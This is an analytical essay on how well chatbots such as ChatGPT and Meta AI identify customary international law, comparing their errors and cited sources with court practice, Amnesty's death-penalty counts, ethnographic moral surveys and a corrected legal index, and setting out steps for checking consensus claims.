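Deeks and Hollis first asked about torture. ChatGPT answered that customary international law prohibits it, citing treaties, national laws, court rulings, international resolutions and states' condemnation of one another. When asked about Nigeria, it cited the country's Anti-Torture Act of 2017 and described continuing problems with enforcement. Meta AI's answer omitted the Act but cited a 2018 presidential panel's report on a Nigerian police squad. ChatGPT gave similar accounts of Argentina, Brazil, China and Malaysia, and noted that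 Malaysia had no specific law against torture. Deeks and Hollis were impressed that ChatGPT covered both the formal rules and the failures to follow them.

ChatGPT also answered that no state was a persistent objector to the ban. Meta AI first listed states accused of torture, but breaking a rule is different from objecting to it. After further prompting, Meta AI gave the same answer as ChatGPT.

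The death penalty was a better test, because many states have abolished it and many have not. Both chatbots answered that custom doesn't prohibit it. ChatGPT added, unprompted, that international law limits the penalty to serious crimes and forbids it for certain groups, such as pregnant women. Deeks and Hollis then tried to mislead ChatGPT by suggesting that the states that still execute people might be persistent objectors. ChatGPT rejected this, distinguishing a few states' objection to a rule from a widespread difference in practice, and a consensus within Europe from a worldwide one. This is encouraging, because chatbots often agree with a user who suggests a wrong answer.

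The chatbots did less well when the researchers asked how many states would have to abolish the death penalty before custom prohibited it. ChatGPT first correctly declined to give a number, but then suggested that consistent abolition by about 75–80% of states (about 145 to 154 of the UN's 193 members), from all regions and with clear opinio juris, would strengthen the case. Meta AI attributed a threshold of 100 to 120 states to "some scholars" and one of 50 to 70 to others, without naming any of them. None of these figures appears in the Commission's conclusions. A user could easily mistake ChatGPT's range for a legal test and, because ChatGPT also listed 55 states that keep the death penalty, conclude that only a few more abolitions would create a customary prohibition.

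Both chatbots also rejected a territorial sea of 15 nautical miles. ChatGPT named six states that claimed more than the usual 12, including Peru and Somalia, and noted that other states didn't widely recognise these claims.

Deeks and Hollis considered the conclusions on torture, the death penalty and the territorial sea accurate. But textbooks state these conclusions plainly, so a model could learn them without learning much about what individual states do. The answers about Nigeria and Malaysia are better evidence that ChatGPT had learned something about state practice.

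### Harder questions

The researchers next asked what happens when a state joins a treaty with a reservation that the treaty doesn't allow. Suppose a government joins a human rights treaty but reserves the right to execute people for crimes they committed at 17. Lawyers have proposed three answers:

- The state has not joined the treaty at all, because the reservation was a condition of its consent (the integrity approach).
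- The state has joined, the reservation has no effect, and the government must stop these executions (severability).
- The state has joined, but the article on executions doesn't apply between it and the states that objected to its reservation (compatibility, also called opposability).

ChatGPT treated severability and compatibility as the same approach, although the choice between them could decide whether the treaty protects a prisoner on death row. According to Deeks and Hollis, its first answer also seemed to favour severability, the view of the UN Human Rights Committee. The committee's members are independent experts, and some states, including the United States, disagree with it. When the researchers asked whether the United States was a persistent objector to severability, Meta AI answered yes, while ChatGPT answered that state practice was too varied to establish a fixed rule.

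The last major topic was a state's responsibility for armed groups and other non-state actors. ChatGPT correctly identified two competing tests for this responsibility. In a 1986 case about American support for the Contras in Nicaragua, the ICJ held that a state must have had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations occurred. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in the case of Duško Tadić, accepted a looser standard of "overall control" of an organised armed group. ChatGPT described effective control as the dominant test and said that states across the Global South widely accepted the underlying principle of responsibility. It named South Africa, Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan, Indonesia, Mexico, Brazil, India and the Philippines.

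### Checking the sources

Deeks and Hollis then asked ChatGPT for sources, and "things began to unravel". The table combines these checks with earlier ones on torture and the territorial sea.

| ChatGPT's claim | Evidence it gave | What Deeks and Hollis found |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria has legislated against torture | The Anti-Torture Act of 2017 | The source is accurate |
| China's highest court has upheld the ban on torture | Two cases, from 2014 and 2016, in which courts overturned convictions involving forced confessions | The main reason may have been that someone else had confessed |
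| Australia objected to Peru's claim to a 200-mile territorial sea | Sources on Australia's own 12-mile territorial sea | No objection to Peru's claim |
| Ten Global South states accept responsibility for groups they control | One report on violence against lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people in Africa | One mention of "effective control" and no evidence of the ten states' positions |
| African states have stated their views on this responsibility | The 1010th meeting of the African Union's Peace and Security Council | No mention of control or state responsibility |

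The report on Africa came from a human rights centre at the University of Pretoria. It could not have supported the whole claim, because six of the ten countries are in Asia or Latin America. When Deeks and Hollis objected, ChatGPT agreed that the report was a poor source and suggested looking at each state's statements in a regional organisation, such as Egypt's in the Arab League. The suggestion was sensible, but the researchers found nothing relevant in the record of the African Union meeting, which concerned the fight against Boko Haram around Lake Chad.

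The mistake about Australia matters because silence sometimes counts as acceptance. If Australia never protested when it could and should have, a lawyer might cite its silence in Peru's favour, but a false report of a protest would make Australia's record look like evidence against Peru. When the researchers pressed ChatGPT, it withdrew the claim that Australia had protested, but this doesn't prove that Australia never did, because ChatGPT had no better evidence for its second answer than for its first.

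Meta AI made cruder errors. It invented an ICJ opinion finding that custom doesn't prohibit the death penalty, cited a nonexistent 2019 UN resolution, and described the *Nicaragua* case as a 2001 US Supreme Court decision. The invented opinion supported a correct conclusion, so someone who checked only the conclusion would have missed the error. When Deeks and Hollis asked for evidence on armed groups, Meta AI supplied inaccurate citations about self-determination, a different subject. The two also found its answers more generic and more centred on the United States than ChatGPT's.

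These results can't provide an error rate because Deeks and Hollis held only a few conversations, did not repeat the questions systematically, and assigned no scores. They followed up on answers that interested them, so the sources they checked are not a random sample. They acknowledge that their experiments establish nothing definitive. The version of ChatGPT they used had information only up to July 2024, and developers have since released much more capable models.

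Expert checkers can also miss errors. Deeks and Hollis repeat ChatGPT's statement that China's Supreme People's Court overturned both convictions, but a regional court in Inner Mongolia cleared Huugjilt, a teenager executed in 1996. Their footnote on overall control cites a 1995 ruling in the *Tadić* case, although the tribunal adopted that test in 1999. Neither of these small errors affects their argument, but a study that scored models would need several lawyers to check each answer independently, preferably without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

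### The method ChatGPT described

Deeks and Hollis also asked ChatGPT how it decided whether a rule was customary. It replied that it looked for state practice and opinio juris, assessed whether the practice was consistent and representative, and distinguished existing law from proposals for new law. They called this "a very conventional — and comforting — response", but did not believe it. They argued that the model's training text includes many descriptions of how lawyers identify custom, so it can produce what looks like a lawyer's analysis without having examined any state's practice.

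In a separate conversation, Deeks and Hollis asked ChatGPT for a more technical explanation of how it works. It replied that it predicted likely words and did not independently evaluate evidence, which they found revealing. This reply describes language models better than the first one did, but it is weak evidence, because ChatGPT could have learned it from articles about language models, just as it learned the first from articles about custom. The better reason to doubt the first reply is that when the researchers asked for the evidence, they often got irrelevant documents.

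Their description is less accurate for a chatbot that can search. Such a chatbot can find and read a government's statement while preparing an answer, so it may examine some state practice. A test of it should record which documents it opened and whether they support each claim. Otherwise, the test could miss that a polished report with fifty links has the same defect as ChatGPT's answer about the Global South.

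### How courts find custom

Courts rarely survey the world's governments before announcing a rule, so it would be unfair to compare chatbots with a court that does. In *Customary International Law: How Do Courts Do It?*, Choi and Gulati (2015) examined how international courts apply the two-part test in practice and concluded that the courts ignore it. Courts often find new customary rules, and they rely mainly on treaties to support them.

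Treaties are convenient evidence because they are written down and governments have agreed to them. But the Commission warns in its conclusions that even a rule found in many treaties is not necessarily customary. Governments may write a treaty to record a rule that already binds everyone, or to create a duty that would not otherwise exist. In the second case, signing could even suggest that a government thought custom did not require what it was promising.

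A question about debt had prompted scholars to look more closely at such evidence. Choi and Gulati recall that after Saddam Hussein's fall, Iraq's new government inherited roughly $140 billion of debt, some of it presumably spent on palaces and on weapons to put down revolts. Lawyers wanted to know whether customary international law excused a government from repaying such "odious" debts. The answer in the treatises was no, but many were at least half a century old. Some governments had also refused to pay the debts of earlier regimes, as the communist governments of Russia and China did with the debts of the monarchies before them. These refusals count as practice, but they don't show whether a government thought it had a legal right to refuse, because it may have been short of money or hostile to its creditors.

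The German scholar Stefan Talmon also found a gap between the ICJ's stated method and its judgments. He distinguished three ways the Court arrives at a rule. In induction, it infers the rule from what states do and say. In deduction, it derives the rule from a more general principle. In assertion, it states the rule without showing how it found it. *The International Court of Justice and the Judicial Politics of Identifying Customary International Law* (Petersen, 2016) reports his conclusion that in most cases the Court "has simply asserted the rules that it applies". Talmon thought assertion allowed judges to make law.

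Omri Sender and Michael Wood, who had led the Commission's work on custom, disagreed with this description. *Secret Custom or the Impact of Judicial Deliberations* (2022) quotes them as writing that assertion is "essentially a way of drafting a judgment", not a method for finding custom. A court might examine the practice of many states and then publish only its conclusion.

*Secret Custom*, whose author had worked as a legal officer at the ICJ, offers some support for this. The judges deliberate in private, and the text has to attract a majority. Of the thirteen people surveyed about the process, ten thought that drafting as a group encouraged shorter reasoning that relied on sources such as earlier judgments or UN resolutions instead of a review of state practice. They were more divided on whether evidence was missing because the judges could not agree to present such a review, with seven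 answering "somewhat likely" and six "not likely". Thirteen answers are too few to settle how the Court works, and they can't show that the judges had examined the evidence in any particular case.

Sender and Wood are right that a short judgment doesn't prove that the judges did no research. But Talmon's complaint still applies for anyone who has to rely on the judgment, because an outsider can't tell whether the judges researched a rule thoroughly or assumed it. The same is true of a chatbot's unsupported answer, though the Court has safeguards that the chatbot lacks. States can present evidence and challenge each other's claims, and individual judges can publish dissents.

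Petersen suggests that judges might avoid discussing state practice, even when they have evidence of it, because they fear appearing selective. A court that discusses practice has to choose examples, and the losing side can accuse it of choosing the ones that suited the result. Hirschl and Scalia made the same charge against users of foreign law. The Court can look more impartial by relying on a rule that both parties accept or on a widely supported international document. If Petersen is right, this fear leads judges to publish less of the evidence that readers would need to check whether the examples were chosen selectively.

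Even the Court's more thorough work covers few countries. In 2012 it decided whether Italian courts could hear claims against Germany over crimes committed during the Second World War. Its discussion of state practice on immunity was unusually extensive, yet Bradley (2014), in *A State Preferences Account of Customary International Law Adjudication*, notes that the Court used legislation from only ten states, about 5% of the UN's members, and court decisions from about a dozen. National courts are no more systematic. Ryngaert and Hora Siccama (2018), in *Ascertaining Customary International Law*, studied cases from 2000 to 2014 and found that national courts usually relied on treaties, non-binding documents, scholars or international courts instead of the textbook method.

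Courts have practical reasons for these shortcuts. *Customary International Law in the Reasoning of International Courts and Tribunals* points out that no court could examine nearly 200 states for every rule in every case, that many records are inaccessible, and that judges work in a limited number of languages. Proving a well-established rule afresh each time would also be wasteful. But in two of the shortcuts the chapter identifies, a court treats a rule as custom because the ICJ or the International Law Commission has said it is. When later courts repeat such a statement, they add authorities but no evidence from states, much as websites do when they copy one campaign group's count.

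### What models could add

A model can be useful without matching an ideal court. If a judge would otherwise consult ten familiar countries, an assistant that finds Nigeria's torture law and a relevant Malaysian report improves the search, even if it gets some of the other countries wrong. Deeks and Hollis got more than forty pages of material in under forty minutes. They hoped models might make the search for custom more democratic by drawing on countries and languages that international lawyers usually neglect.

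They concluded that ChatGPT had not yet done this as they had hoped, although they thought its potential deserved further study. Its failure on the Global South is especially discouraging because such help would be most valuable for those states. A lawyer who already knew the practice of France or the United States could spot an error about those countries more easily than one about Kenya or the Philippines.

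Giving a model the documents is more promising than relying on what it learned in training. Deeks and Hollis describe Google's NotebookLM, which allowed users to upload 50 files of up to 500,000 words each and ask questions about them. For the ICJ's advisory opinion on climate change, 91 states and international organisations submitted more than 10,000 pages, which one research project set out to classify. A model could tabulate each state's position in such a collection, with the supporting passage. Lawyers could then check a sample of entries, including some where the model had found no position, because a missing statement is harder to notice than an invented one.

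Other researchers have begun to use collections of this kind. Deeks and Hollis cite two preliminary experiments in which Tamar Megiddo applied language models to existing datasets. One concerned whether a military occupation can become unlawful, and the other whether custom requires states to prevent cross-border harm from greenhouse gases. They also cite a team that used UN Security Council records from 1994 to 2024 to train and evaluate four models. Such work can test how well a model handles a known record, which is a different skill from answering a question about custom from memory.

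Bradley argues that on many disputed questions most countries have no relevant practice, often because the situation is new. If 15 states have acted and the other 178 have never faced the problem, a model that reads everything will still find only 15 examples. It should report the positions of the other 178 as unknown rather than count them for or against the rule. A court would still have to decide whether 15 states are enough to establish the rule.

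Someone also has to decide what counts as practice. *Theoretical Approaches to CIL and Its Interpretation* (2024) argues that researchers can't derive a rule just by collecting facts, because they need some idea of the rule before they know which facts are relevant. For example, researchers looking for practice on "state responsibility for armed groups" might count a government's apology for a militia's attack or exclude it as mere diplomacy. A model can apply the chosen definition to more documents than a lawyer could read, but if the definition is poor, the model will also repeat the mistake across more countries.

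### A predicted effect on the law itself

Deeks and Hollis worry most that models could "corrupt" international law. They acknowledge that they have no data to prove even the first step of this prediction, which is that models already give too much weight to whatever their training text repeats most often. Campaign groups and scholars publish a great deal about human rights, while many governments publish little. A model might therefore report the campaigners' view as the law, even though custom depends on what states do and accept.

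The next step is automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. As models improve, lawyers may find that the answers usually match their own research and stop looking for exceptions. If enough lawyers do this, the models' answers could shape what people generally believe the law is. Governments would then have a reason to publish large amounts of text supporting their preferred rules, hoping that developers would train models on it. Those models would repeat the governments' positions to more lawyers, which would give governments a further reason to publish.

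Custom is unusually vulnerable to this kind of feedback because acceptance is part of what makes the law. A chatbot that misstates a French statute doesn't change the statute. But suppose that chatbots wrongly tell officials in many foreign ministries that custom requires some practice, and the officials follow it and publicly describe it as a legal duty. Their statements would then be evidence of opinio juris, and the false claim could eventually become true. Bradley discusses a related puzzle that scholars have long struggled with, the "chronological paradox". If states must believe that a practice is already law before it can become law, it is hard to see how any new custom could begin. It could begin with a mistaken belief, and a widely used chatbot could spread the same mistake to many governments at once.

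The danger may be smaller than this suggests. Foreign ministries employ lawyers whose job is to resist inconvenient claims about their country's duties, and opposing governments can publish text too. Publishing legal views is also normal for a state. The UN General Assembly encouraged governments to support collections of their practice, and official statements are proper evidence of custom. The abuse would be in repetition, because a government that publishes its position many times is still only one state.

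Deeks and Hollis mention a specialised model built on UN documents as a possible protection, but note that states could still try to influence it through the number and content of the documents they submit. A simpler safeguard would be to make the model list each state once, with that state's own statement or conduct. A government could still lie about its views or conduct, but it could not make its position look more widely shared by publishing more.

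## Checking a claim of agreement against the records

For the death penalty, a list covering every country already exists. Amnesty International's *Death Sentences and Executions 2025* (2026) sorts 199 countries into four groups by their position on 31 December 2025. Amnesty campaigns for abolition, so it has an interest in a high count of abolitionist countries, but it names the countries in each group, so anyone who doubts an entry can look up that country's law.

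### Counting the death penalty

| Amnesty's group | Countries | Share of countries | Share of the world's people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolished for all crimes | 113 | 57% | 21% |
| Abolished for ordinary crimes only | 9 | 5% | 4% |
| Abolished in practice | 23 | 12% | 8% |
| Retain it | 54 | 27% | 67% |

"Ordinary" crimes include murder. The nine countries in the second group keep the penalty only for exceptional cases, such as crimes under military law. The countries in the third group keep it for murder but have executed nobody for at least ten years and seem to have a policy against executions. The last column uses rounded UN population estimates for 2025, with a world total of 8.2 billion.

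With these figures, one can test several claims that people might make about "most" of the world.

| Claim | Count | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Most countries have abolished the death penalty for all crimes | 113 of 199 | Yes (57%) |
| Most countries have abolished it in law or practice | 145 of 199 | Yes (73%) |
| Most countries have joined the worldwide treaty to abolish it | 92 of 199 | No (46%) |
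| Most countries executed someone in 2025 | 17 of 199 | No (9%) |
| Most countries that retain it executed someone in 2025 | 17 of 54 | No (31%) |
| Most people live in a country that retains it | 5.5 of 8.2 billion | Yes (67%) |
| Most people live in a country that executed someone in 2025 | 2.5 of 8.2 billion | No (30%) |

Most countries do not keep the death penalty, but most people live in countries that do, because large countries tend to keep it. Sixteen countries have more than 100 million people, and twelve of them keep the penalty: China, India, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Japan, Egypt, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Vietnam. Those twelve alone have about 58% of the world's people.

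The finding that most countries have abolished the death penalty is fairly secure. Of the 199 countries counted, 113 have abolished it completely, and 14 of them would have to bring it back before the total fell below half. Excluding the six that are not UN members, which include Kosovo and Taiwan, changes little. Among the 193 members, 109 (56%) have abolished it for all crimes and 141 (73%) in law or practice.

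Whether most people live in countries that retain the death penalty depends heavily on India. India hanged four men in March 2020 and then executed nobody through the end of 2025. If it completes ten years without an execution and Amnesty reclassifies it, the share of people living in retaining countries will fall from 67% to about 49%, based on today's populations. This could happen without any change in Indian law, even if Indian courts, which passed 128 death sentences in 2025, continue to pass them.

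Smaller changes of this kind may come sooner. According to Amnesty International's *Southeast Asia* (2026), Indonesia reached ten years without an execution in 2026, and Malaysia is due to do so in 2027 and Thailand in 2028. Reclassifying all three would raise the count from 145 to 148 and lower the population share to about 62%.

Amnesty also uses some judgement in deciding which countries have abolished the penalty in practice. The United States has been the only country in the Americas to execute anyone for 17 years, yet Amnesty lists twelve others there, including Cuba and Jamaica, as retaining the penalty, presumably because it doesn't think they have a settled policy against using it. Six countries in sub-Saharan Africa are also on that list without a known execution in the past decade. Someone who looked only at the ten years would therefore count at least 163 countries as abolitionist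 in law or practice. On the other hand, courts in 11 of the 23 countries that Amnesty calls abolitionist in practice passed new death sentences in 2025, including at least 49 in Sri Lanka. Someone who thought this incompatible with abolition would count 134. All three totals are comfortable majorities, so a careful writer can say "most" without settling the argument. (ChatGPT's figure of 55 retaining states, in its answers to Deeks and Hollis, was close to Amnesty's 54.)

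Secrecy makes some claims about executions much less reliable than others. Amnesty recorded 2,707 executions in 2025, at least 2,159 of them in Iran. But China treats its figures as a state secret. Amnesty believes that China executes thousands of people a year, but it has no reliable number, so it includes only two Chinese executions in the world total. The claim that most executions take place in Iran, though true of recorded executions, may therefore well be false. The count of 17 executing countries is safer because Amnesty needs to confirm only that a country executed people, not how many, though it could still miss a secret execution in a country such as Laos or Belarus.

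None of these figures measures public opinion.

### Seven values in sixty societies

Moral views are harder to list by society. The attitude surveys often rely on students or people with internet access. The other main worldwide source is anthropologists' descriptions of peoples they lived among. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, used such descriptions to test a theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. If the theory is right, people everywhere should approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's property.

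The researchers sampled 60 societies from six regions of the world in a large archive of ethnographies. Each society had to have at least 1,200 pages of reliable description and an anthropologist who had stayed for more than a year and knew the language. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms and recorded whether each presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. They found 962 such judgements, and 961 were favourable. The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia, who, according to one anthropologist, admired open theft because it showed dominance. Seven other paragraphs described the Chuuk as valuing respect for property.

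The figure of 961 out of 962 counts judgements found in paragraphs, and many of these come from the same society, so it doesn't mean that 99.9% of societies agree. The number of societies with at least one favourable judgement is much lower.

| Behaviour | Favourable judgements | Societies (of 60) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 218 | 54 | 90% |
| Helping relatives | 214 | 47 | 78% |
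| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 | 73% |
| Returning favours | 151 | 43 | 72% |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 35 | 58% |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 | 53% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 9 | 15% |

Curry and colleagues found approval in 264 of the 420 combinations of sixty societies and seven behaviours, and no relevant judgement in the other 156 (37%). Perhaps those peoples didn't regard the behaviour as a moral matter, or perhaps no anthropologist wrote about it. Missing records probably account for many of the gaps, because the researchers found approval of more of the seven behaviours in societies that the archive covers at greater length (a correlation of 0.43).

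One can still set limits on the true number of societies that approve of each value by counting every gap first as disapproval and then as approval. Between 54 and 60 societies approve of respecting property, and between 32 and 60 approve of bravery. Even if every gap is counted as disapproval, most societies in the sample approve of six of the seven values, though the majority for bravery is narrow. For dividing disputed resources, the range is 9 to 60, so this evidence can't establish a majority.

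The coding adds some uncertainty. The researchers treated any mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, which may have inflated the favourable count. Two of them coded first, and a third person who didn't know the hypothesis then coded the 1,426 paragraphs they had judged relevant. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two sets of codes scored 0.58 overall but only 0.14 for dividing resources, mainly because the third coder had included sharing in general. The coders discussed their differences until they agreed. They had disagreed only about whether a paragraph was relevant, not whether it was favourable or unfavourable, so the near-absence of disapproval is more certain than the number of societies in each row.

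Each cultural group counts once here, including the Koreans, the Highland Scots and the Copper Inuit of Arctic Canada. The sources date from 1704 to 2009, and about half appeared before 1967. They can support a claim about most of the societies that anthropologists have described well, but they don't establish what people in most countries, or most people alive, think today.

Some of the societies are also related, so they are not fully independent evidence, just as countries that copied one another's laws are not. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. The designers of the sample spread it across the world to reduce the problem, but Curry and colleagues accept that it remains. For example, the sample includes the Hausa, the Kanuri, the Kurds, the Somali and the Wolof, who are all mainly Muslim.

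### How much the agreement covers

Curry and colleagues defined each value so broadly that societies with opposite rules could both count as sharing it. Their category of returning favours includes both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving people who apologise. A society that expects a murdered man's brothers to kill the murderer could therefore count as sharing this value with one that expects them to accept an apology. The researchers also note that societies differed over who could own what, including whether people could own other people, so a finding that most societies respect property doesn't show whether most would condemn slavery.

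Societies may also rank the same values differently, but the study did not measure rankings. The researchers had the impression that some peoples put family before the wider group and others did the reverse. In a comment published with the study, the philosopher David Wong gives an example from within Confucianism. Confucius held that a son should not report his father to the authorities for stealing a sheep, while Xunzi later held that a son should do what is right even against his father's wishes. Both men valued family and justice, so a list of shared values can't predict what either would tell the son to do.

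In another comment, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other for a shared payment. The player who had done more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer. A survey that asked only whether fairness is good would have recorded complete agreement between them.

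The psychologist Paul Bloom objected that the seven values leave out much of morality, including the treatment of the dead, hitting people, and nearly everything to do with sex. Curry and colleagues replied that their theory may eventually explain some of this, but conceded that this remains to be seen. For now, the study can't help a user who asks whether most societies condemn adultery or homosexuality.

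Bloom also asked what evidence would prove the theory wrong. The theory allows that people may disapprove of one cooperative behaviour when it conflicts with another. On this account, the Chuuk thief was admired because dominance outweighed property. The explanation may be correct, but someone reporting what societies believe should still count the Chuuk judgement as an exception.

### A machine reads 256 societies

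Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to the whole archive. They listed words and phrases for each value, such as "clan" for family and "split the difference" for fairness, and had a program count them in 9,653 paragraphs labeled as being about ethics. Of the archive's 331 societies, 256 had paragraphs with that label. The program found most of the seven values in most of these 256 societies.

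This is much weaker evidence than the larger number suggests. The program gives the same score to "helping your family is morally good" and "helping your family is morally bad", as Alfano and colleagues acknowledge. It also reports values too often. People had found approval of dividing disputed resources in 15% of the original 60 societies, but the program reported it in 58%. For helping one's group, the figures were 73% and 95%.

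The program matched the human coders on about 80% of paragraphs, which is a poor result given how rare the values are. People had marked 138 of the 2,436 paragraphs from the original societies as concerning family values, so a program that never marked any would have been correct on 94% of them. The program marked 579 paragraphs, of which 110 were right and more than four in five were mistakes.

Alfano and colleagues argue that the program probably overcounts by a similar amount in the other 196 societies, since the moral words are about as frequent there, and that the true figures are therefore similar too. This is a reasonable guess, but similar word frequencies don't show that people in those societies approve of the same things. Someone would have to read a sample of the paragraphs to check. The researchers did read some and found apparent counterexamples that don't show up in the word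 counts. One anthropologist wrote that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity. Another reported that the Pashtun of northern Pakistan encourage children to steal, as a sign of self-reliance. The researchers interpret such cases as conflicts between values.

The problems are common in this kind of research. *Gods are watching and so what?* lists systematic gaps, unrepresentative samples and outdated categories among the weaknesses of databases built from ethnographies.

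### When a legal database is wrong

Claims about law can also be wrong, even though a researcher can look up a statute. In 1998 four economists published the antidirector rights index, which gave each of 49 countries a point for each of six legal protections it offered shareholders against the people who run a company. The index appeared to show that common-law countries, such as Britain and the United States, protected investors better than civil-law countries, such as France and Germany. More than a hundred published studies later used the index.

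Spamann (2008), in *'Law and Finance' Revisited*, collected the data again for 46 of the countries. The economists had relied mainly on secondary sources, such as an accounting firm's guides to doing business abroad. Spamann, a legal scholar at Harvard, sent questions to local lawyers, checked their answers against the law and wrote a 15-page protocol for deciding doubtful cases. He corrected 33 of the 46 scores, and the correlation between the old scores and the new ones was only 0.53. The United States fell from five points, the highest score in the sample, to two, the lowest, and the advantage of common-law countries disappeared. The published version, *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited* (2010), reports the same number of corrections and the same correlation.

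Such errors can distort a claim about consensus. One of the six protections, for example, lets shareholders with 10% of a company challenge major decisions in court or make the company buy their shares. The original index credited 24 of the 46 countries (52%) with this protection. Spamann found it in 44 (96%), all but Mexico and Pakistan. Someone who cited this well-known index accurately could therefore have reported that countries were evenly divided, when nearly all of them had the protection.

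Many of the mistakes came from applying a vague definition inconsistently. Austria and Germany had almost identical rules giving existing shareholders the first chance to buy new shares, but only Austria got a point. Finland and the United States both allowed, but did not require, companies to use a method of electing directors that helps minority shareholders, but only the United States got a point. The scoring would be defensible only if both countries got the point or neither did.

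Spamann's own scores also depend on how he read the definitions. He reports that he chose the most sensible readings, which also gave results closest to the original. Under a reading that kept the United States at five, the correlation with the old index dropped to 0.28, and common-law and civil-law countries had almost the same average. Some of the original economists later accepted most of his corrections but redefined parts of the index, and again found better protection in common-law countries. Spamann argues that the new definitions are poor, partly because one of them depends on whether a law permits something explicitly or only by implication. Both sides now largely agree on what the statutes say but still disagree about what to count.

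Spamann also describes a check that mostly failed. Another pair of researchers had sent local experts the original scores for their own country and asked whether anything had changed since. The experts pointed out only eight errors. He suspects that when they saw an existing score, they read the vague definitions in whatever way made it correct. A person checking a chatbot could make the same mistake, and would do better to look up a country's law before reading what the chatbot wrote about it.

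### Text and practice

A database can code every law correctly and still misrepresent what governments do. A count of countries that protect free speech, based only on their constitutions, would include North Korea, whose constitution promises it, and leave out Australia, whose constitution has no such clause.

There are similar cases involving the death penalty. The children's convention cited in *Roper* bans executing people for crimes committed before the age of 18, and Iran and Saudi Arabia have both ratified it. According to Amnesty International, in 2025 Iran executed at least one person, and Saudi Arabia two, for crimes they allegedly committed before that age.

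The Gambia is difficult to classify even with all the documents. In March 2025 it removed the death penalty for murder and treason, but other laws still allow it, including one on terrorism. The constitution also still authorises it, because parliament rejected a bill for a new constitution that would not have. The Gambia has joined the worldwide treaty on abolition, yet its courts passed three death sentences in 2025. A researcher could count it as abolitionist based on the treaty, as retaining the penalty based on the constitution, or as partly abolitionist based on the criminal code. Amnesty lists it among the 54 countries that retain the penalty.

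### Checking a model's claim

Suppose a chatbot answers that "about 145 countries, nearly three quarters of the world, have abolished the death penalty". Both numbers match Amnesty's, but the sentence is misleading. A user could discover this in six steps.

1. **Fix the unit of count.** Decide what the claim counts, and whether it describes written law, conduct or opinion. "Three quarters of the world" sounds like people, but the number is a count of countries. Fix the date as well.
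2. **Ask for a list by country.** The chatbot should give each country's status and a source for it, and mark the countries it doesn't know. Count the entries, because they may not add up to the number in the answer.
3. **Open the sources.** Check a random selection, not just the countries you know best. If 20 random entries all prove correct, the error rate for the whole list is probably below about 14%. At that rate, 20 of the 145 countries would be wrong, and the rest would still be a majority. But 16 of the 113 countries that have abolished the penalty for all crimes would also be wrong, and the remaining 97 would be slightly less than half. A narrow majority needs a larger check.
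4. **Look for missing regions.** Compare the list with the UN's list of members. If it omits most of the Pacific islands or central Africa, ask about those countries by name, and don't treat the ones without an answer as agreeing or disagreeing.
5. **Seek counterexamples.** In a new conversation, ask which countries contradict the claim. A search for countries that still pass death sentences would turn up Sri Lanka and Tanzania, both of which are among the 145.
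6. **Recount under another definition.** Leaving out the countries that have only stopped using the penalty reduces 145 to 122. Leaving out those that keep it for exceptional crimes reduces it to 113.

The user can now correct the sentence to "145 countries have abolished the death penalty in law or practice, and 113 of them have abolished it for all crimes". "Most countries" was true throughout, but "three quarters have abolished it" was wrong because 23 of the 145 still have laws that allow the death penalty for murder.

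Few people will do all this for a casual question, but asking the chatbot for its list and recounting under a second definition takes a few minutes and would have exposed the error in this example. A lawyer who plans to use the claim in court should do the rest and have somebody else classify a few countries without seeing the chatbot's list.

The same steps work for moral claims, but the list will usually be shorter. If a chatbot says that most societies value fairness, the user can ask which societies, who described them and when, and what counted as a fair division. A chatbot that relied on Curry and colleagues could list only 9 of 60 societies, because their records on dividing disputed resources cover no others. A narrower definition, such as equal shares for everyone, might leave even fewer.

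### When the chatbot can search

A chatbot that searches the web can do some of this checking itself, especially for dates. A model that finished training in early 2026 could not have learned that Indonesia had gone ten years without an execution, but it could find Amnesty International's October statement online. Copying an up-to-date list is also easier than remembering the laws of 199 countries.

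Even with search, a chatbot can get definitions wrong. A news report may shorten "abolished in law or practice" to "abolished", and a chatbot that reads only the report will repeat the mistake and link to a real source. Search also cannot supply unpublished records, such as China's execution figures.

A user can test whether search improves a chatbot's answers by asking the same questions with search on and off. The best questions have a known answer because some organisation keeps a list by country. For each reply, the user should check the total, the date and the definition separately, and open the cited page to see whether it supports all three. A reply that gives 145 and links to Amnesty would have the right total but the wrong definition if it said that all 145 countries had changed their laws.
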